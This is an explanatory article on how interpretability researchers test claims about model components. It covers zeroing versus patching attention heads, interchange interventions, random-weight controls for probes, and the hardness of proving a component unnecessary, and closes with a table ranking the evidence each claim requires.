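Removing a component shows whether the model can still produce a behaviour without it, and inserting the component's value from another input shows whether that value can change the output. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) requires sets of attention heads to do well on both tests.

Their prompts contain long strings of symbols. One version has 50 Bs, 150 Cs and 50 As, and another has 150 Bs, 50 Cs and 50 As. The model then chooses between two words, neither of which is correct. The change in the logit difference between the two versions is the count effect, Δ. The two scores are

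- shrink = 1 − |Δ after zeroing the heads| / |Δ|
- match = 1 − |Δ − change caused by patching| / |Δ|

The second score comes from patching each head with its average output from the other version and averaging the results for the two directions. Suppose Δ = 2. If an effect of 0.4 remains after zeroing, shrink is 0.8. If patching moves the output by 1.5, match is 0.75. If it moves the output by 3, match is only 0.5, because overshooting Δ lowers the score.

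Zeroing a head could damage the model so badly that both versions produce the same logit difference. Shrink would then be perfect even if the head carried no information about the counts. Patching has the opposite weakness, since a head may be able to change the output even if other heads would preserve the whole effect without it.

In Pythia-410M, with the Bs before the Cs, a single head had a shrink of 0.91 and a match of 0.97, but the whole count effect was only 0.24 logits. With the Cs first, the effect was 1.97 logits, and 12 heads reached a shrink of only 0.66 and a match of 0.76. Random heads from the same layers had shrink scores of 0.02 to 0.07.

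Li and colleagues chose eight heads using only symbolic prompts with yes/no answers. Zeroing those heads also lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on a task where the model reads written reports and picks whichever of two claims more reports support. Zeroing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points.

Even a high match doesn't show that the heads could do the task alone, because the rest of the model keeps running during the patch. Li and colleagues say this explicitly. Joshi and colleagues similarly describe what patching finds as a sufficient "control handle". Testing whether a set of heads is enough by itself requires replacing everything outside the set with uninformative values.

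### Testing a stated hypothesis

A drop or a successful patch tests an account of what a component does only if the account predicts the size or direction of the change. An *interchange intervention* is a patch used to test such a prediction. The researcher writes a simple algorithm, assigns one of its variables to a component, and makes the same swap in the algorithm and in the network. Under Geiger and colleagues' theory of causal abstraction, the algorithm counts as a faithful description if both respond in the same way.

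Suppose a model adds three numbers, and we hypothesize that component A holds the sum of the first two. The model answers 6 for 1 + 2 + 3. We then rerun it on that input, but replace A's value with the one it takes on 4 + 7 + 6. The hypothesis predicts an answer of 11 + 3 = 14. If A held only the first number, the answer would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if it held only the second, 1 + 7 + 3 = 11. If we had instead removed A and the answer had changed, that result would fit all three accounts. The share of swaps for which the network gives the predicted output is called the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

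More than one account can fit a perfect score. If A held the first two numbers separately and a later component added them, the swap would also give 14. Comparing A's values on 4 + 7 and 5 + 6 could separate these accounts, since the values should be identical if A holds only the sum. Méloux and colleagues mapped two XOR algorithms onto one network, and both had perfect interchange accuracy. A search that can choose freely among directions may also find one that passes the test through a dormant pathway.

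A claim that a component *represents* something often rests on a probe, which needs its own control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a neuroscience experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found brain activity that appeared to respond to the photographs. The equivalent control for a language model is to train the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights.

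When the study did this for BERT, an older language model, probes for whether a film review was positive did better than chance at every layer. But their results were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from those on 100 randomly initialised copies of the model. Much of the information the probes used was evidently available in the words themselves and survived a pass through random layers. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better on BERT than on the random copies only at the middle layers.

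### No change on the tested inputs

A component whose removal changes nothing on any test input may still matter on an untested one. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, showed this for a classifier of handwritten digits. Each image has 16 blocks, and each block takes one of four values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction on 510 held-out images, but 15 were needed to do so on all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images.

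For each of the four extra blocks, Simas gives two images that match on all the blocks kept so far but receive different predictions. His blocks are parts of the input, but the same logic applies to internal components. If every combination of values can occur, a block is unnecessary exactly when fixing it at a constant changes no prediction.

Simas could check all the images because the classifier consists of decision trees, which divide the possible inputs into a manageable number of regions. In general the task is much harder. For a model written as a compact circuit of logical operations, he proves that checking whether one input is removable is coNP-complete. A single counterexample shows that the input matters and is easy to verify, but no known method can quickly confirm in every case that none exists.

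Most of the 4.3 billion images look nothing like a digit, so a user who submits only real handwriting may not care about them and might be satisfied with a statistical guarantee. If removing a component changes the model's output on none of 1,000 fresh inputs, drawn at random from those the model will receive, then with 95% confidence the removal changes the output on fewer than about 0.3% of all such inputs. The inputs have to be fresh because a component chosen for having no effect on a test set will necessarily pass when tested on that set again. The guarantee also stops holding if the model later receives different kinds of input.

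### Whether a unique explanation is needed

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply to their findings. On this view, an explanation only has to predict what the model will do or help someone control it, so it doesn't matter if several explanations pass. They apply this to the dispute over the direction in GPT-2 small's layer 8 MLP. If the goal is to change the output by moving along that direction, the direction works whether or not the intact model uses it. They also point out that two formulations of classical mechanics posit different entities but make identical predictions.

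The reply holds as long as the competing explanations imply the same result for what the user intends to do. In the A-or-B model, {A} and {A, B} both imply that forcing A to 1 will switch the output on, so either is adequate for someone who only wants to do that. But {A} also implies that deleting A will disable the behaviour, which is false. The two formulations of mechanics imply the same result for every experiment.

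*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is sympathetic to the pragmatic view but argues that it doesn't remove the need for statistical controls, since a method can look useful on a benchmark yet do no better than it would on a random network. It also argues that realists, who believe a network implements one true algorithm, may be right but need evidence that singles out that algorithm.

The claims in the table run roughly from weakest to strongest.

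| Claim about component A | Evidence it requires | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A influences the output | A change in a stated output measure, beyond noise, under a stated removal mode and on stated inputs | What A carries; whether another removal mode would give the same result |
| A is needed | A drop larger than those from matched controls, under several removal modes; for a single answer, a rerun in which that answer becomes wrong | Whether a retrained model or a different model would need A |
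| A is sufficient | The behaviour survives when everything outside A takes uninformative values; restoring A in a corrupted run supports only the weaker claim that A can steer the full model | Whether other components are also sufficient; whether the intact model relies on A |
| A represents X | X is easier to read from A than from the same part of randomly initialised networks, and swapping A's value between inputs changes the output as a change in X would | Whether A carries other variables too; whether other components also carry X |
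| A is the mechanism | A stated algorithm predicts the results of removals, insertions and joint interventions on new inputs, and each rival fails at least one of these tests | Rivals that nobody has proposed; inputs outside the tested set |
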